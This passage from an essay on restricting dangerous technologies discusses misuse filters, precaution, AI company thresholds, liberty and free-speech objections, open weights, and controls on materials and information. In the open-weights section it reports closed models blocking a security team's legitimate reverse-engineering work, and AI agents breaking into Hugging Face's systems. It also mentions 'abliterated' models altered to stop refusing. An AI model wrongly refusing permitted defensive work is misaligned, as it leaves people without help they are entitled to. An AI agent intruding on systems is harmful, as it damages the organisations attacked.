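Anderljung and Hazell argue that restriction is justified here. Chemical attacks are hard to defend against because there are so many possible targets, and punishment comes too late for the victims. The restriction can also be fairly precise. A provider could host the model on its own computers, withhold molecules above a set toxicity, and keep a record of who asked for what. Researchers who need such results, for example to develop antidotes, could apply for approval. Most people looking for medicines would lose little, because they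 don't want extremely poisonous molecules.

Even if access to a model is restricted, a skilled person could build another from the same public sources. Anderljung and Hazell answer that reducing the number of people able to do harm is still worthwhile. It is, but the people who could build a model may also be the most able to make the molecules it generates. Anderljung and Hazell therefore expect controls outside AI to matter more. A molecule can't hurt anyone until somebody makes it, so companies that make chemicals to order could screen their customers' requests.

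The case for restriction is weaker for spear phishing, which is fraud by personal messages that seem to come from someone the victim trusts. These messages are hard for a model to distinguish from ordinary marketing emails, so a filter would block many honest users and miss many fraudsters. Anderljung and Hazell think it may be best to detect suspicious messages when they arrive, whether or not AI wrote them.

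### Rare disasters, unknown rates and irreversible releases

The formula multiplies averages, which gives the right answer only if the misuses a filter catches are as harmful on average as those it misses. This is unlikely for destructive capabilities. Suppose that 999 out of every 1,000 misuses do 1,000 units of harm each and the last one does 49 million. The average is still about 50,000, but 98 per cent of the harm comes from one misuse in a thousand. If the filter catches 80 per cent of the ordinary misuses but always misses the disastrous one, its true score is 0.4 instead of the 20 given by the formula.

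Filters probably fail most often against the most dangerous attackers, because skilled attackers are both better at evading them and more able to carry out a large attack. A developer should therefore measure the share of harm that a filter prevents, although this is much harder than counting blocked requests. The developer might have to accept a filter that lets through most petty misuse and concentrates on a few subjects.

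The number of misuses is also mostly unknown. The evidence is consistent with anywhere from one in 100 million to one in a million capable people attempting mass murder in a given year. If the rate of misuse in the worked example could be ten times higher or lower than the best guess, the filter's score would lie between 2 and 200, and the ban's between 0.05 and 5. The filter is worth having anywhere in that range, and would stop being worthwhile only if there were less than one misuse for every two million uses. The ban is worth having in only part of the range, so the decision to impose it depends on the unknown rate of misuse. Uncertainty about attackers is therefore a much better reason to hesitate over a burdensome restriction than to reject a precise one that imposes little burden.

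Irreversible decisions raise a different problem, because the formula compares restricting with not restricting and leaves out the option of deciding later. Suppose that publishing a model's weights would bring benefits of 10 units a year for ten years, with a 10 per cent chance of also causing 80 units of harm a year over the same period. The expected benefit is 100 units and the expected harm is 80, so withholding the model scores 0.8 and publishing comes out ahead, with an expected gain of 20 units.

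But suppose a year of testing would reveal whether the danger is real. The developer would give up the first year's benefit and then publish the model only if it turned out to be safe. There is a 90 per cent chance of that, and a safe model would bring 90 units over the remaining nine years, so the expected gain is now 81. If the developer could instead host the model and withdraw it at any time, and a year of use was as informative as a year of testing, releasing it at once would be slightly better. The expected gain would be 83, because users would get the first year's benefit. The same benefits and dangers can therefore justify releasing a hosted model immediately and delaying an open-weight one. The value of a delay depends on whether anyone learns something during it.

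### Precaution and its victims

When the probabilities are unknown and the harm could be enormous, one option is to follow the precautionary principle and restrict the technology until there is good evidence that it is safe. The Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992, contains a mild version for the environment, under which scientific uncertainty is no reason to delay cost-effective measures against damage that could be serious or irreversible. A stronger version puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to release the technology.

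OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rules for dangerous capabilities, applies the stronger version to its most dangerous category of models. OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards for such a model. More recently, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed that all developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before their models pass each of a series of capability thresholds.

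The best argument for precaution is that restricting too much is easier to reverse than restricting too little. A government can lift an unnecessary restriction a few years later, but it can't recall a published weapon design or bring back the dead. Waiting for evidence of harm also works badly when the first clear evidence might be a catastrophe.

The usual reply is that precaution also harms people. Some die of a disease that could have been treated if research had not been restricted, and others have their hospital records lost to hackers through a flaw that a restricted model would have found. Nobody can name these people, so they have less influence on policy than the victims of an attack. The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein has argued that the strong version of the precautionary principle rules out every choice, including precaution itself, because restricting a technology also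 creates risks.

There is evidence of such benefits in cybersecurity. According to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*, OpenAI's researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 unknown flaws in the Firefox browser that its maker, Mozilla, classified as high severity. Mozilla has begun to release fixes. OpenAI also says it has sent 304 critical findings, with proposed repairs, to the developers of Linux, an operating system that runs much of the internet. If OpenAI had kept the model from everyone until it could prove the model was safe, those flaws might have stayed open for attackers to discover.

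How large the loss is matters as much as whether there is one. Righetti's central estimate is that small groups starting epidemics would cause about 2,000 expected deaths a year. A restriction that halved this toll would save 1,000 lives a year. If it also delayed by one year a treatment that would save 5,000 people annually, the restriction would take five years to save as many lives as the delay cost. But if the true expected toll is nearer 8,000, as the skew in his estimates suggests, it would take only fifteen months.

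Restrictions can also make a technology less safe. Anderljung and Hazell warn that if academics lose access to the most advanced models, fewer independent people will be able to examine what the models can do. But they also note that stopping misuse can make a technology more useful. One study they cite estimated that people would see 300 times as much spam if companies didn't invest in stopping it, and few would rely on email with that much spam.

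Both arguments are sound, but they apply most strongly to different decisions. Precaution is a good reason to delay an irreversible release during testing but a weak reason for a permanent ban, because nobody can prove that a useful technology will never help an attacker. Some objections to restriction, such as those about free speech, don't depend on weighing harms against benefits.

### The thresholds AI companies use

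AI companies set thresholds rather than publishing scores of this kind. Each threshold describes what a model must be able to do before it needs stronger safeguards.

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 concerns significant help for people with basic technical training who want to make known weapons, and CB-2 concerns novel weapons that could do much more damage. The company has applied safeguards against the CB-1 danger since it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, when it couldn't rule out that the model gave such people serious help. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists a revision of the CB-2 threshold among the changes to its policy by August.

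Anthropic judged in November 2026 that Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by thezvi, quotes some of the test results. In a scenario about viruses that infect bacteria, 13 of 16 participants thought they could not have finished in the allotted 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing participants' work without it would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 days for work done with the earlier Opus 5.5. But no report so far had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model still overestimated how original its ideas were. thezvi agrees with Anthropic's decision but asks what result would have changed it. Without an answer, outsiders can't tell how close the model came.

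OpenAI's *Updating our preparedness framework* defines two capability levels: High, which could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical, which could open new ones. "Severe harm" means thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. This is far below Bostrom's threshold of more than a billion deaths.

| OpenAI threshold | Who gets help | What becomes possible | Current status |
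| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High, biology and chemistry | Novices with a basic relevant background | Making a known biological or chemical threat | OpenAI has treated models as High since July 2025 |
| Critical, biology and chemistry | Experts, or nobody if the model can do all the work with laboratory equipment | A highly dangerous new threat; for a model working alone, a known regulated one also counts | Neither Critical model below got its rating for biology |
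| High, cybersecurity | Attackers in general | Much larger numbers of attacks, or automated discovery and use of software flaws | GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Cyber |
| Critical, cybersecurity | Anyone who can give the model a general goal | New kinds of attack on well-defended systems, with no person guiding each step | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Cyber |

OpenAI's cybersecurity ratings for its models have risen quickly. The company first treated a model as High in February 2026. On 7 August, it said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out that Astra was Critical. By 1 September, it had concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model had crossed the Critical threshold. Astra had found unknown flaws in a well-defended browser and an operating system and combined them into working attacks.

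Two days later OpenAI released Astra broadly (OpenAI, *Safety overview*, 2026), so a Critical rating does not prohibit release. The company had delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards, which it then judged sufficient. It initially limited the most advanced hacking functions to a small group of testers. In November it released GPT-6 Cyber, which it had built for security work, only to vetted customers.

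OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of test requests designed to get around its safeguards, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also expected the safeguards to cause legitimate users more trouble than it ultimately wanted, but gave no figure for how much legitimate work they would stop, so nobody outside the company can calculate how well targeted they are.

The companies' thresholds depend mainly on who a model could help and how much. The two levels for biology roughly follow Bostrom's trade-off, in which an attack that does more damage is dangerous even if fewer people can carry it out. None of the thresholds includes a number of people able to carry out an attack, although OpenAI refers to this indirectly. It describes the danger of High capability in biology partly as more frequent attacks, and its *Frontier Governance Framework* includes "significantly lowering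 the barriers to entry for malicious actors" in its definition of cyber risk.

The number of people with access makes a large difference. On one set of assumptions, the formula for the tolerable number of capable people gave a limit of about 10,000. Suppose a model would make one in a thousand of its users capable of mass harm. If the developer gave it to 100 vetted customers, probably none of them would become capable. If ten million people used it, about 10,000 would, which is the whole limit. If the developer published the weights, it wouldn't know how many users there were. The model would reach the same capability threshold in all three cases. Companies do consider the number of users when they decide who gets access, but they don't say how many capable people would be too many.

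A practical reason for leaving the number out is that a company can test before release whether a model helps novices with laboratory work, but it can't test how many people will use the model or what other resources they will have. OpenAI requires that the dangers it tracks most closely be measurable. It also compares the help a model gives novices with the help they could get from tools available in 2021. If every company instead compared its new model only with its rivals' current ones, each could conclude that its model added very little, even while the number of capable people grew steadily.

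OpenAI's thresholds may soon change. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported in August 2026 that the company was rewriting the framework. For standards shared by all developers, OpenAI now favours thresholds based largely on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, which it calls its closest approximation to a model's IQ. Such thresholds would make models from different companies easier to compare. But two models with the same perplexity could differ greatly in how much they would help a novice make a virus, especially if one developer had removed dangerous biology from the training data.

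## Objections from liberty, free speech and concentrated power

Weighing the harm a restriction prevents against the benefits people lose means adding everyone's gains and losses together. But most of the people who lose access have done nothing wrong and never would. In the last chapter of *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill used the sale of poisons to discuss whether the state may limit what people can have because a few others would misuse it.

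### Mill on poisons

Mill accepted that the state may act to prevent a crime before it happens. He thought it would be right to ban poisons if their only use were murder. But people also want them for innocent and useful purposes, and a ban can't stop murderers without stopping everyone else. He also warned that governments can abuse the power to prevent crime far more easily than the power to punish it, because almost any legitimate freedom makes some crime easier.

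Mill accepted warning labels, since buyers cannot wish to be ignorant of what they have bought. He objected to requiring a doctor's certificate for every purchase because it would make poison always expensive and sometimes impossible to get. He preferred a register in which the seller would record the time of the sale, the buyer's name and address, the kind and quantity of poison, and the buyer's stated purpose. A buyer without a prescription might also have to bring a witness. These rules would barely hinder honest buyers but would make it hard for a poisoner to escape detection. Britain had required something similar for arsenic since 1851.

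A register deters only people who mind being caught, and the police usually consult it after somebody has died. That may be acceptable when a poisoner kills one or two people. Suppose 100 people a year would each poison one victim, and a register deters 99 of them, so that one person still dies each year. If each of the 100 could instead start an epidemic that killed a million people, the one who wasn't deterred would still kill a million. A register would also do least to deter the "apocalyptic residual", the people who would cause mass destruction even at great cost to themselves.

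Mill allowed stronger measures against particular people. He thought the authorities could stop someone evidently preparing a crime, and could place a special legal restriction on a man already convicted of drunken violence. He opposed limiting the number of public houses to reduce temptation, partly because it would inconvenience everyone in order to restrain the people who drank too much. But when one attack could kill thousands, evidence about a particular person may come too late. Any restriction imposed before that evidence exists has to be justified by how dangerous the object is.

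### Dangerous objects and self-defence

The philosopher Hugh LaFollette offered a justification of this kind in "Gun Control" (2000). He calls an object inherently dangerous if we can predict from its nature or design, without statistics, that it will cause harm. Guns qualify because their designers meant them to injure and keep making them better at it. Cars kill many people too, but their designers try to make them safer. LaFollette imagines a scale from nuclear weapons and live grenades down to butter knives and feathers, and thinks the state has more reason to control objects nearer the dangerous end.

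In deciding whether to ban something, LaFollette also considers the evidence that it causes harm, how grave and widespread the harm would be, and what people gain from having it. If the potential harm is great enough, moderate evidence is sufficient to justify a ban. He would ban bullets designed to pierce protective vests, since their only purpose is to cause harm, but he would not ban shotguns.

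He answers the complaint that most gun owners are innocent by saying that most drunk drivers don't crash either. A single drunk journey only risks harm, but a policy of allowing drunk driving is certain to kill people, even though nobody can say in advance who will die. This argument is strongest for objects that people misuse often. If someone might use a weapon once in a century or never, even a policy of allowing it only risks harm, so the argument has to depend on how grave the harm would be.

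In *Is There a Right to Own a Gun?* (2003), the philosopher Michael Huemer defends a prima facie right to own a gun, meaning one that only strong enough reasons can override. He imagines a killer breaking into a house. The victim reaches for a gun by the bed, but an accomplice takes it away, and the killer stabs the victim to death. Huemer argues that the accomplice has done something close to murder. A government that confiscates guns can predict that some owners will die because they lack one, and he doesn't think that not knowing who they will be excuses it. LaFollette also appeals to victims nobody can name, but Huemer counts those who die because of a ban.

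Huemer concludes that, to be justified, a ban would have to prevent many times more harm than it caused. Under the misuse-use formula, a score slightly above 1 would not justify one. He compares a ban to a jury convicting an innocent man to prevent a riot that would kill several people. Almost everyone thinks that convicting him would be wrong.

Jeff McMahan, another philosopher, replied that the fundamental right is to security, so a ban that makes people much safer respects that right even if it removes one means of defence. Huemer (2016) answered in *Gun Rights and Noncompliance* with the case of a woman whose violent husband outweighs her by fifty pounds and has threatened to kill her. She is no safer if neither of them has a gun. This is a good objection to a ban without exceptions, but a law could license guns for people under threat. If that law made everyone else safer, few people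 would have reason to complain.

The two sides also disagree about how useful guns are for defence. LaFollette cited a study that found nearly 43 suicides, murders and accidental deaths for each time someone used a household gun to kill in self-defence. Huemer pointed out that 37 of these deaths were suicides and that most people who defend themselves with a gun kill nobody. Counting only deaths therefore makes it easy to underestimate the value of guns for defence.

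Huemer also argues that people who own guns for sport or protection are the most likely to obey a ban, while criminals would keep their guns. The United States had about 270 million guns when he wrote, and a gun can last a century. This is a strong objection to banning something already widespread, but a much weaker one to restricting a weapon that almost nobody has yet, or an AI model whose weights the developer hasn't published.

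*Controlling Guns* (LaFollette, 2001) favors a remedy closer to Mill's register. People could keep their guns but would be liable for any harm done with them, even if they weren't at fault, much as owners of dynamite are in most jurisdictions. This preserves access for careful owners. But no individual could pay for an epidemic, and the threat of a lawsuit wouldn't deter someone who expected to die in the attack.

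### A nuclear weapon and a kitchen knife

Almost everyone accepts a ban on private nuclear weapons, and almost nobody would ban kitchen knives. A sound principle should explain both judgements.

| | Kitchen knife | Handgun | Nuclear weapon |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deaths one user can cause | Usually one or a few | Occasionally dozens | Tens of thousands to millions |
| Value for private defence | Some | Disputed, possibly large | Very little |
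| Other legitimate uses | Daily, in nearly every home | Hunting and sport | Almost none |

The bomb is worse than the knife on every row, so comparing them directly can't show which difference matters most. Changing one feature at a time helps.

Even if nuclear weapons had many legitimate uses, that would be a reason to allow supervised use, but not private ownership. From the 1950s the United States tried to develop such uses, in a programme that tested nuclear explosives for excavation and for releasing natural gas. If the programme had succeeded, the government might have used the explosives itself or supervised a few contractors, but it would hardly have sold them to the public.

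Gun-rights writers who reject private nuclear weapons usually say that such weapons can't serve as legitimate self-defence. Public Discourse argues that defence must be proportionate to the threat, and Spontaneous Order argues that nobody can use a nuclear bomb without indiscriminate destruction. Both points are right about using the bomb, but an owner might hope to deter attackers without using it, as states do. Suppose 100 million people each owned a bomb, and the bombs deterred everyone who could be deterred. Even if only one owner in 100 million attacked each year, which is the bottom of the range the evidence suggests, somebody would destroy part of a city about once a year. Defensive value therefore can't justify private ownership when the possible harm is this large.

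The same problem affects the argument that citizens need weapons to resist tyranny. The philosopher Samuel Wheeler argued that people have at least a prima facie right to whatever they need to stop a threat to their rights, including one from their own government. LaFollette replied that rifles are unlikely to stop a modern army, so the argument would also justify howitzers and perhaps biological and tactical nuclear weapons. If private arms are only meant to make oppression harder, rifles kept in locked cabinets would be enough.

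Knives would remain legal even if they were useless for defence, because people need them to cook. People accept this even though killers use knives in more than a thousand murders a year in the United States, while no private person has ever killed anyone with a nuclear weapon. The important difference is therefore how much harm there would be if anyone could own the object, rather than how much there has been. If a new kind of kitchen knife let its owner kill 100,000 people, its usefulness for cooking would not be enough to keep it on open sale.

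Severity matters most in these cases, and the number of legitimate uses mainly affects what kind of restriction makes sense. LaFollette's notion of inherent dangerousness combines severity with the designer's purpose. His test would group DNA synthesis machines and general AI models with cars because their designers, unlike a bomb's, don't intend harm. Yet a well-meant tool could help someone cause as large a disaster as a weapon could. Capable AI models are hard to regulate because they have as many everyday uses as a knife but could, at worst, do far more harm than a gun.

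### When publishing is protected speech

A further objection is that publishing knowledge or model weights may be a form of speech. In the United States, the First Amendment limits the government, so a company that refuses to answer a question or keeps its weights private doesn't violate anyone's constitutional rights, but a law that forbids publication or requires a licence might violate them. Courts are especially hostile to prior restraint, which means stopping a publication in advance instead of punishing it afterwards.

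In the best-known case about dangerous technical knowledge, the US government sued The Progressive magazine in 1979 to stop it from publishing an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had pieced the design together from public sources and interviews, but the government sued under the Atomic Energy Act, which restricts information about nuclear weapons design even when someone works it out without seeing secret documents. Judge Robert Warren temporarily blocked the article. He doubted that it was a do-it-yourself guide, but thought it might help a medium-sized country build a bomb sooner. He reasoned that wrongly blocking the article would seriously infringe the magazine's freedom, but wrongly allowing it could lead to nuclear annihilation.

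Before an appeals court could decide the case, a Wisconsin newspaper printed a letter containing similar information. The government dropped the case, and the magazine published the article. The judge's reasoning is a version of the argument that a published secret can't be recalled, but the order couldn't stop other people from working out the same secret. Szilard faces the same problem in Bostrom's thought experiment. The article probably gave almost nobody the ability to build a weapon, since private readers still had no fissile material.

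A dispute over whether the US government could restrict the publication of encryption code also ended without a final answer. SAN's *The US has classified code as weapons before* (2026) describes how the government treated strong encryption as a munition in the early 1990s. Daniel Bernstein, a Berkeley student, wanted to publish an encryption program, but the rules required him to register as an arms dealer and get a licence. A federal judge ruled that code is speech, and in 1999 an appeals panel found the restrictions unconstitutional. The appeals court then withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, but never completed the rehearing because the government relaxed the rules.

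The law on model weights is even less settled. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, published by Lawfare, concludes that it is unclear whether weights are speech, but that any licensing system for them should include First Amendment protections anyway. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that people use source code to express ideas to one another, while weights are mainly instructions for machines. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) similarly concludes that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights.

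An opposing article in Lawfare argues that language models have a strong claim to count as "pure speech" because they are models of expressive activity. A restriction would then face strict scrutiny, under which the government must show that the rule is narrowly tailored to serve a compelling interest. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* takes a middle position. It gives the example of a chatbot that names Paul as the best Beatle, an opinion that its developer and its user might both reject. Such an answer isn't easily understood as one person's message to another, but the article doesn't conclude that models have no constitutional protection.

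Rozenshtein's distinction is plausible, since nobody reads billions of numbers to find out what a developer thinks. But it can't rest only on the fact that a machine is needed to read the numbers, because a machine is also needed to read a digital recording of a speech, which the First Amendment plainly protects. A better distinction is that a model, unlike a recording of what a person said, can produce answers nobody has ever given and, with the right tools, carry out tasks.

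*AI + 1A* (Barthold, 2026) focuses on the model's answers, arguing that Americans have a right to receive information whatever its source and that developers exercise editorial control when they choose training data and guardrails. Bet On It's *LLMs and SCOTUS* goes further, arguing that if AI output is speech, almost all regulation of AI is illegal, because existing models pose no imminent danger. A reader replied that much regulation covers conduct, such as safety testing, and that AI agents act as well as speak.

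The imminence test also applies mainly to people who urge others to break the law, and courts can treat detailed help with a crime differently. In 1997 a federal appeals court allowed victims' relatives to sue the publisher of a manual for contract killers. The publisher had conceded, for that case only, that it intended to help murderers, so the ruling is a weaker guide to how courts would treat a developer who intends no harm.

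Free speech is also a moral question, whatever American courts decide. Müller (2006) argues in *Some Information Is too Dangerous to Be on the Internet* that information should not spread if every use of it would be wrong, and gives the example of a way to kill all life on Earth at once. He opposes political censorship, and would let Al-Qaeda keep a website defending its views but not one explaining how to make bombs. Mill similarly thought a poison could be banned if its only use were murder. Both rules cover few cases, because dangerous information often has good uses too. Knowledge of how a virus spreads could help an attacker, for example, but vaccine designers also need it.

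The best reply to the free-speech objection is that free speech protections allow some restrictions. Preventing mass death is as compelling an interest as a government can have, so even under strict scrutiny the dispute would probably be about whether the evidence justifies a restriction and whether the restriction is narrow enough. A ban on publishing all large models would be very hard to defend, but a rule covering only models that had provided substantial help with weapons in tests would have a better chance.

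A licensing system for models might need protections like those the Supreme Court required for film censorship in 1965. Censors had to decide promptly, bear the burden of proof and obtain a quick ruling from a court. Similar rules would stop an agency from suppressing a model by never answering the application. But they could also force the agency to decide before it had finished testing the model, which would be a serious drawback if the tests took a year.

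### Who keeps the capability

When a restriction succeeds, the capability remains with whoever is exempt, usually governments and a few companies. Governments killed tens of millions of people in the twentieth century, far more than terrorists did. A restriction that reduces the danger from individuals but gives states more power could therefore do more harm than good. The danger would be greatest if enforcement required mass surveillance.

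The United States government has already controlled who can use some AI models. SAN reports that in June 2026 OpenAI agreed to let officials approve customers for GPT-5.6 one by one during a preview period. Weeks earlier, a federal directive had forced Anthropic to disable access to its two most advanced models because officials worried that foreigners could use them. A company that lost access sued. Officials who decide each case separately could reward their supporters or punish their critics, though these events aren't evidence of favouritism.

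Companies can gain from restrictions too. Farahany reports the argument that some calls for regulation may do more to protect profitable business models than to protect the public, and that limits on open-weight models could help companies that sell closed ones.

Restrictions in one country can also increase the influence of companies elsewhere. According to the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, Chinese open-weight models made up 41 per cent of downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models, in the year to February 2026, compared with 36.5 per cent for American ones. In a US government evaluation, models from the Chinese company DeepSeek repeated misleading Communist Party narratives four times as often as American models did. If American companies stopped publishing weights, many users would probably move to Chinese models.

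The best reply to the objection about concentrated power is that many institutions could hold a restricted capability. A limit of 10,000 capable people would allow 500 independent universities, hospitals and companies to have 20 authorized staff each. Published criteria for authorization and appeals to a court would make it harder for officials to exclude their critics. Some authorized staff would still be dangerous, as the 2001 anthrax letters suggest.

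The objection that restricting access concentrates power is much stronger for capabilities that help people scrutinize powerful organizations, or defend themselves against them, than for the ability to make a pathogen. A private citizen who can make a pathogen does almost nothing to protect anyone from an oppressive government.

### Defenders and the open-weights letter

Computer security is the best example of a capability people need for defence. In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, and investigators later found that the agents were OpenAI's. Hugging Face's team tried to analyse the attack with closed models, including Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable. The models' safeguards blocked the requests because they misclassified reverse engineering (working out how a program operates) as an attempted attack. The team finished the investigation with GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight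 model that it could run on its own servers.

The episode resembles Huemer's story of the accomplice, since a measure against attackers took a tool from the victim. A provider could have reduced the problem by vetting security teams beforehand, but a team under attack can't wait long for approval, and it may need to investigate the company that supplies its AI model. Keeping weights private did not prevent the attack, because the agents came from a developer of closed models.

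Later that month, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, urged policymakers not to prohibit open-weight models. According to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, the companies acknowledged "real and distinct risks" in their letter but argued that open models strengthen defence, increase transparency and help people find and repair flaws. They also said that defenders need models with comparable capabilities because attackers use advanced AI. Many of the signatories would benefit commercially from open models, including Nvidia, which sells the chips that run them.

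Dario Amodei, whose company Anthropic sells closed models and did not sign the letter, responded within days. He disputed the claim that open weights make it easier to develop safeguards, and thought they were at least as likely to make it harder. Some evidence supports his view. CBS News found more than 8,000 models on Hugging Face by searching for "abliterated", a label for models altered to stop them refusing requests. That figure doesn't measure misuse, and many of the listings may be variants of the same few models.

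Both sides may be partly right about safeguards. Outside researchers can learn more about how safeguards fail if they have the weights, but a developer can't add improved safeguards to copies that people have already downloaded. Openness could therefore make later models safer, but not the one already published.

thezvi's *The Once And Future Fable #5* has a good reply to the claim that defenders need comparable models. It argues that equal access is a bad outcome, because if everyone gets a model at the same time, attackers can do great damage before defenders finish repairing their systems. Defenders need a better model, and need it first. This is a reason to delay open release, but not to prevent it forever. GLM-5.2 helped Hugging Face even though it wasn't the most advanced model available, so an older open model can still be valuable for defence.

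Some supporters of open models don't want every model to be open. *Open Models, Closed Minds* (Truth on the Market, 2026) argues for a mix of open and proprietary models so that defensive tools spread widely, and adds that companies providing access are often best placed to detect and stop abuse. The Manhattan Institute wants American companies to publish weights regularly, but only after independent tests of the risks.

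The argument from defence is weaker in biology than in computer security. Every hospital, school and business with a network has to defend it, often with the same skills an attacker uses. Few people need to know how to make a dangerous virus to protect others from it, and most of them work in laboratories that a provider can identify. Separate rules for the two fields would therefore make sense, but a general open-weight model may be capable in both. If its weights contain the dangerous biology, its developer can't give hospitals help with computer security without releasing the biology too.

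## Controlling information and materials

Objections to restricting something are weakest when almost no one needs it for a legitimate purpose. Anyone building a nuclear weapon needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and hardly anyone else has a use for either. Such a material is a chokepoint, a scarce input or service that nearly every way of causing a particular harm depends on. A government that controls it can leave most of the related science and industry unrestricted.

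### What makes a chokepoint

An input is easiest to control when it is scarce, when inspectors or sellers can recognize it, and when ordinary people rarely need it. Scarcity means there are fewer holders to watch. In Anderljung and Hazell's formula, a recognizable input raises the share of misuses caught, and a lack of ordinary uses keeps the lost benefit small. There must also be no good substitute, or attackers will use that instead.

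| Input | Scarce? | Recognizable? | Who else needs it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plutonium and highly enriched uranium | Yes | Yes | A few reactors and laboratories |
| Ingredients for chemical weapons | Some are | Mostly, by name | Almost nobody for some, large industries for others |
| Ingredients for home-made explosives | No | Yes, by name and strength | Households, farms and factories |
| Synthetic DNA | Partly, since specialist firms make most of it | Only by comparing its sequence with known dangers | Biology laboratories everywhere |
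| Glass, metal and a battery | No | No | Everyone |

Bostrom's imaginary bomb, in the last row, has no chokepoint, so the authorities in his story end up controlling people instead.

Controlling materials matters more as knowledge spreads. In the earlier example, a tool that replaced both theory and practical skill left 20,000 people able to attack. Cutting access to the materials a hundredfold would reduce that number to 200, however good the tool was.

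### Fissile material

The plants that make plutonium or highly enriched uranium are large and hard to hide. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, member states without nuclear weapons declare their nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency. Its inspectors compare these declarations with the material they can count, weigh and sample, and rely on seals and cameras between visits. They aim to detect the loss of enough material for one bomb before anyone could turn it into a weapon. Separately, a group of supplier countries checks exports of the specialized equipment these plants need.

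The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty doesn't require the five nuclear-armed states it recognizes to open their military stocks to inspection, and India, Israel and Pakistan never joined. The security of most of the world's weapons-usable material, including more than 1,200 tonnes of highly enriched uranium, therefore depends on its owners' guards and record-keeping. A 2004 United Nations resolution requires every state to keep such material from private groups but lets each government decide how.

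Controls on nuclear material have a good record against non-state groups. The International Atomic Energy Agency's database of lost and stolen material, which begins in 1993, includes a few seizures of kilogram quantities, but most cases with weapons-usable material involved grams. Aum Shinrikyo had money and scientists and bought a sheep station in Australia partly to look for uranium, yet it never came close to building a nuclear bomb. The controls have worked less well against governments. The Pakistani metallurgist A. Q. Khan sold uranium enrichment technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

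An experiment in the 1960s suggests that the obstacle to building a nuclear bomb was getting the fissile material, not designing the weapon. The Livermore weapons laboratory in California asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb using only public information. Within about three years, they had a design that the laboratory considered credible. Secrecy about how a bomb works was therefore already a weak barrier twenty years after Hiroshima. No private group has built a nuclear bomb in the sixty years since, but few are known to have tried, so controls on material can't fully explain the absence of such bombs.

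### Keeping knowledge secret

If no material is scarce enough to control, the remaining option is to keep people from learning how to use what they have. An information hazard is true information whose spread could cause harm or help someone cause it. Szilard faced one in real life as well as in Bostrom's story. In 1936 he assigned his patent on the chain reaction to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. After German chemists discovered uranium fission at the end of 1938, he asked physicists in New York and Paris to stop publishing on whether fission released enough neutrons to keep a chain reaction going.

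Enrico Fermi, in New York, agreed reluctantly. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team in Paris declined, replying that the proposal was reasonable but came too late because the American press had already heard of related work. The team published in March and April 1939, and within days of the April paper scientists in Germany were writing to their government about nuclear energy and explosives.

Voluntary secrecy worked better the following year, when American physicists set up a committee to review papers before journals printed them. Szilard also persuaded Fermi to hold back a measurement showing that graphite would work in a reactor. A German team made the same measurement, got a discouraging result, and the German project turned to heavy water, which was much harder to get. Fermi's silence may have slowed the Germans, though historians disagree about how much.

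Withholding research from publication can also reveal that secret work is under way. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that leading Western physicists had stopped publishing on fission, concluded that they were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin to say so. Warning a government about a weapon can likewise encourage it to build one. Szilard and Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt because they feared a German bomb, and the American government went on to build one.

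Official classification adds legal penalties, but it can't stop independent discovery or spies. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in 1949, four years after the United States, with the help of spies inside the Manhattan Project. Bostrom cites the historian David Holloway's judgement that without the spies it would have taken only another year or two. Secrecy might delay an individual much longer than a state, because an individual can't repeat a national research programme. But once one person publishes the result, nobody else has to repeat the work, and Bostrom points out that anyone can now publish instantly and anonymously.

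Biologists faced a similar choice in 2011, when two teams altered bird flu so that it spread through the air between ferrets. An American advisory board first recommended that journals leave out the details, then changed its mind after seeing revised papers, and both papers appeared in full in 2012. By then the controversy had made them far better known than an ordinary virology paper. Withholding the details would also have kept them from people who monitor wild flu strains, who wanted to know which changes to look for.

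### When the least cautious person decides

Szilard needed every team to agree, and one refusal defeated him. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named and modelled this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). If several people can each take an action alone, the person with the most favourable opinion of it decides for everyone. The more people there are, the more likely it is that at least one of them has badly overestimated the action's value, even if nobody is reckless or malicious.

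Suppose that publishing a discovery would do more harm than good, and that each person who knows about it estimates the net value of publishing with some random error. If the standard deviation of the errors equals the net harm, each person has about a 16 per cent chance of wrongly thinking that publication is a good idea.

| People who know the secret | Chance of publication if anyone can publish alone | Chance if a majority must agree |
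| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 16% | 16% |
| 5 | 58% | 3% |
| 11 | 85% | 0.4% |

These figures assume that people make independent errors. Colleagues who have read the same papers tend to make the same mistakes, which weakens the curse and makes a vote less useful.

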